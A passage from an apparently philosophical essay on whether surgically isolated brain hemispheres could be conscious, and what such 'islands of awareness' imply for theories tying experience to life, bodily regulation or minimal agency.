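The operation also cuts the cortex off from deeper parts of the brain that keep it awake. Colombo and colleagues mainly blame the loss of these inputs for the slowing in the isolated hemisphere. The connected hemisphere also lost its links with the other side, but its activity did not slow. If they are right, the isolated hemisphere may be unconscious because nothing wakes it up, rather than because it has nothing to sense or do. The result may therefore not support the view that experience needs contact with a body or the world.

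Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the inputs an isolated hemisphere has lost. If the hemisphere then showed the complex activity typical of waking or dreaming, that would be some evidence that cortex can support experience without a body to control. Deeper brain areas would then be needed only to activate the cortex, which other kinds of stimulation could also do. But those areas might be part of the physical basis of experience, in which case no isolated hemisphere could be conscious, though a whole brain outside its body still might be. The experiment would be difficult to justify because stimulating the brain of someone with epilepsy could cause seizures.

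Even a confirmed island of awareness would not show that experience is possible without self-maintenance, because the cells of an isolated hemisphere or an organoid still metabolise and repair themselves. Seth, who co-wrote both papers on isolated brains, can therefore accept such islands and still hold that experience depends on living material. An island would be harder to reconcile with the view that experience consists in regulating a whole body, because the hemisphere would have no body to regulate.

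Consciousness in an isolated hemisphere would also be a problem for the view that experience requires minimal agency. The hemisphere has no control over its exchange with its surroundings, and the rest of the patient's body supplies its blood. Defenders of the view could say that the hemisphere still acts mentally, perhaps by directing its attention within a dream. But that kind of agency does nothing to keep the hemisphere alive. If it is enough for experience, the agency that experience requires is very different from that of a bacterium swimming towards sugar.
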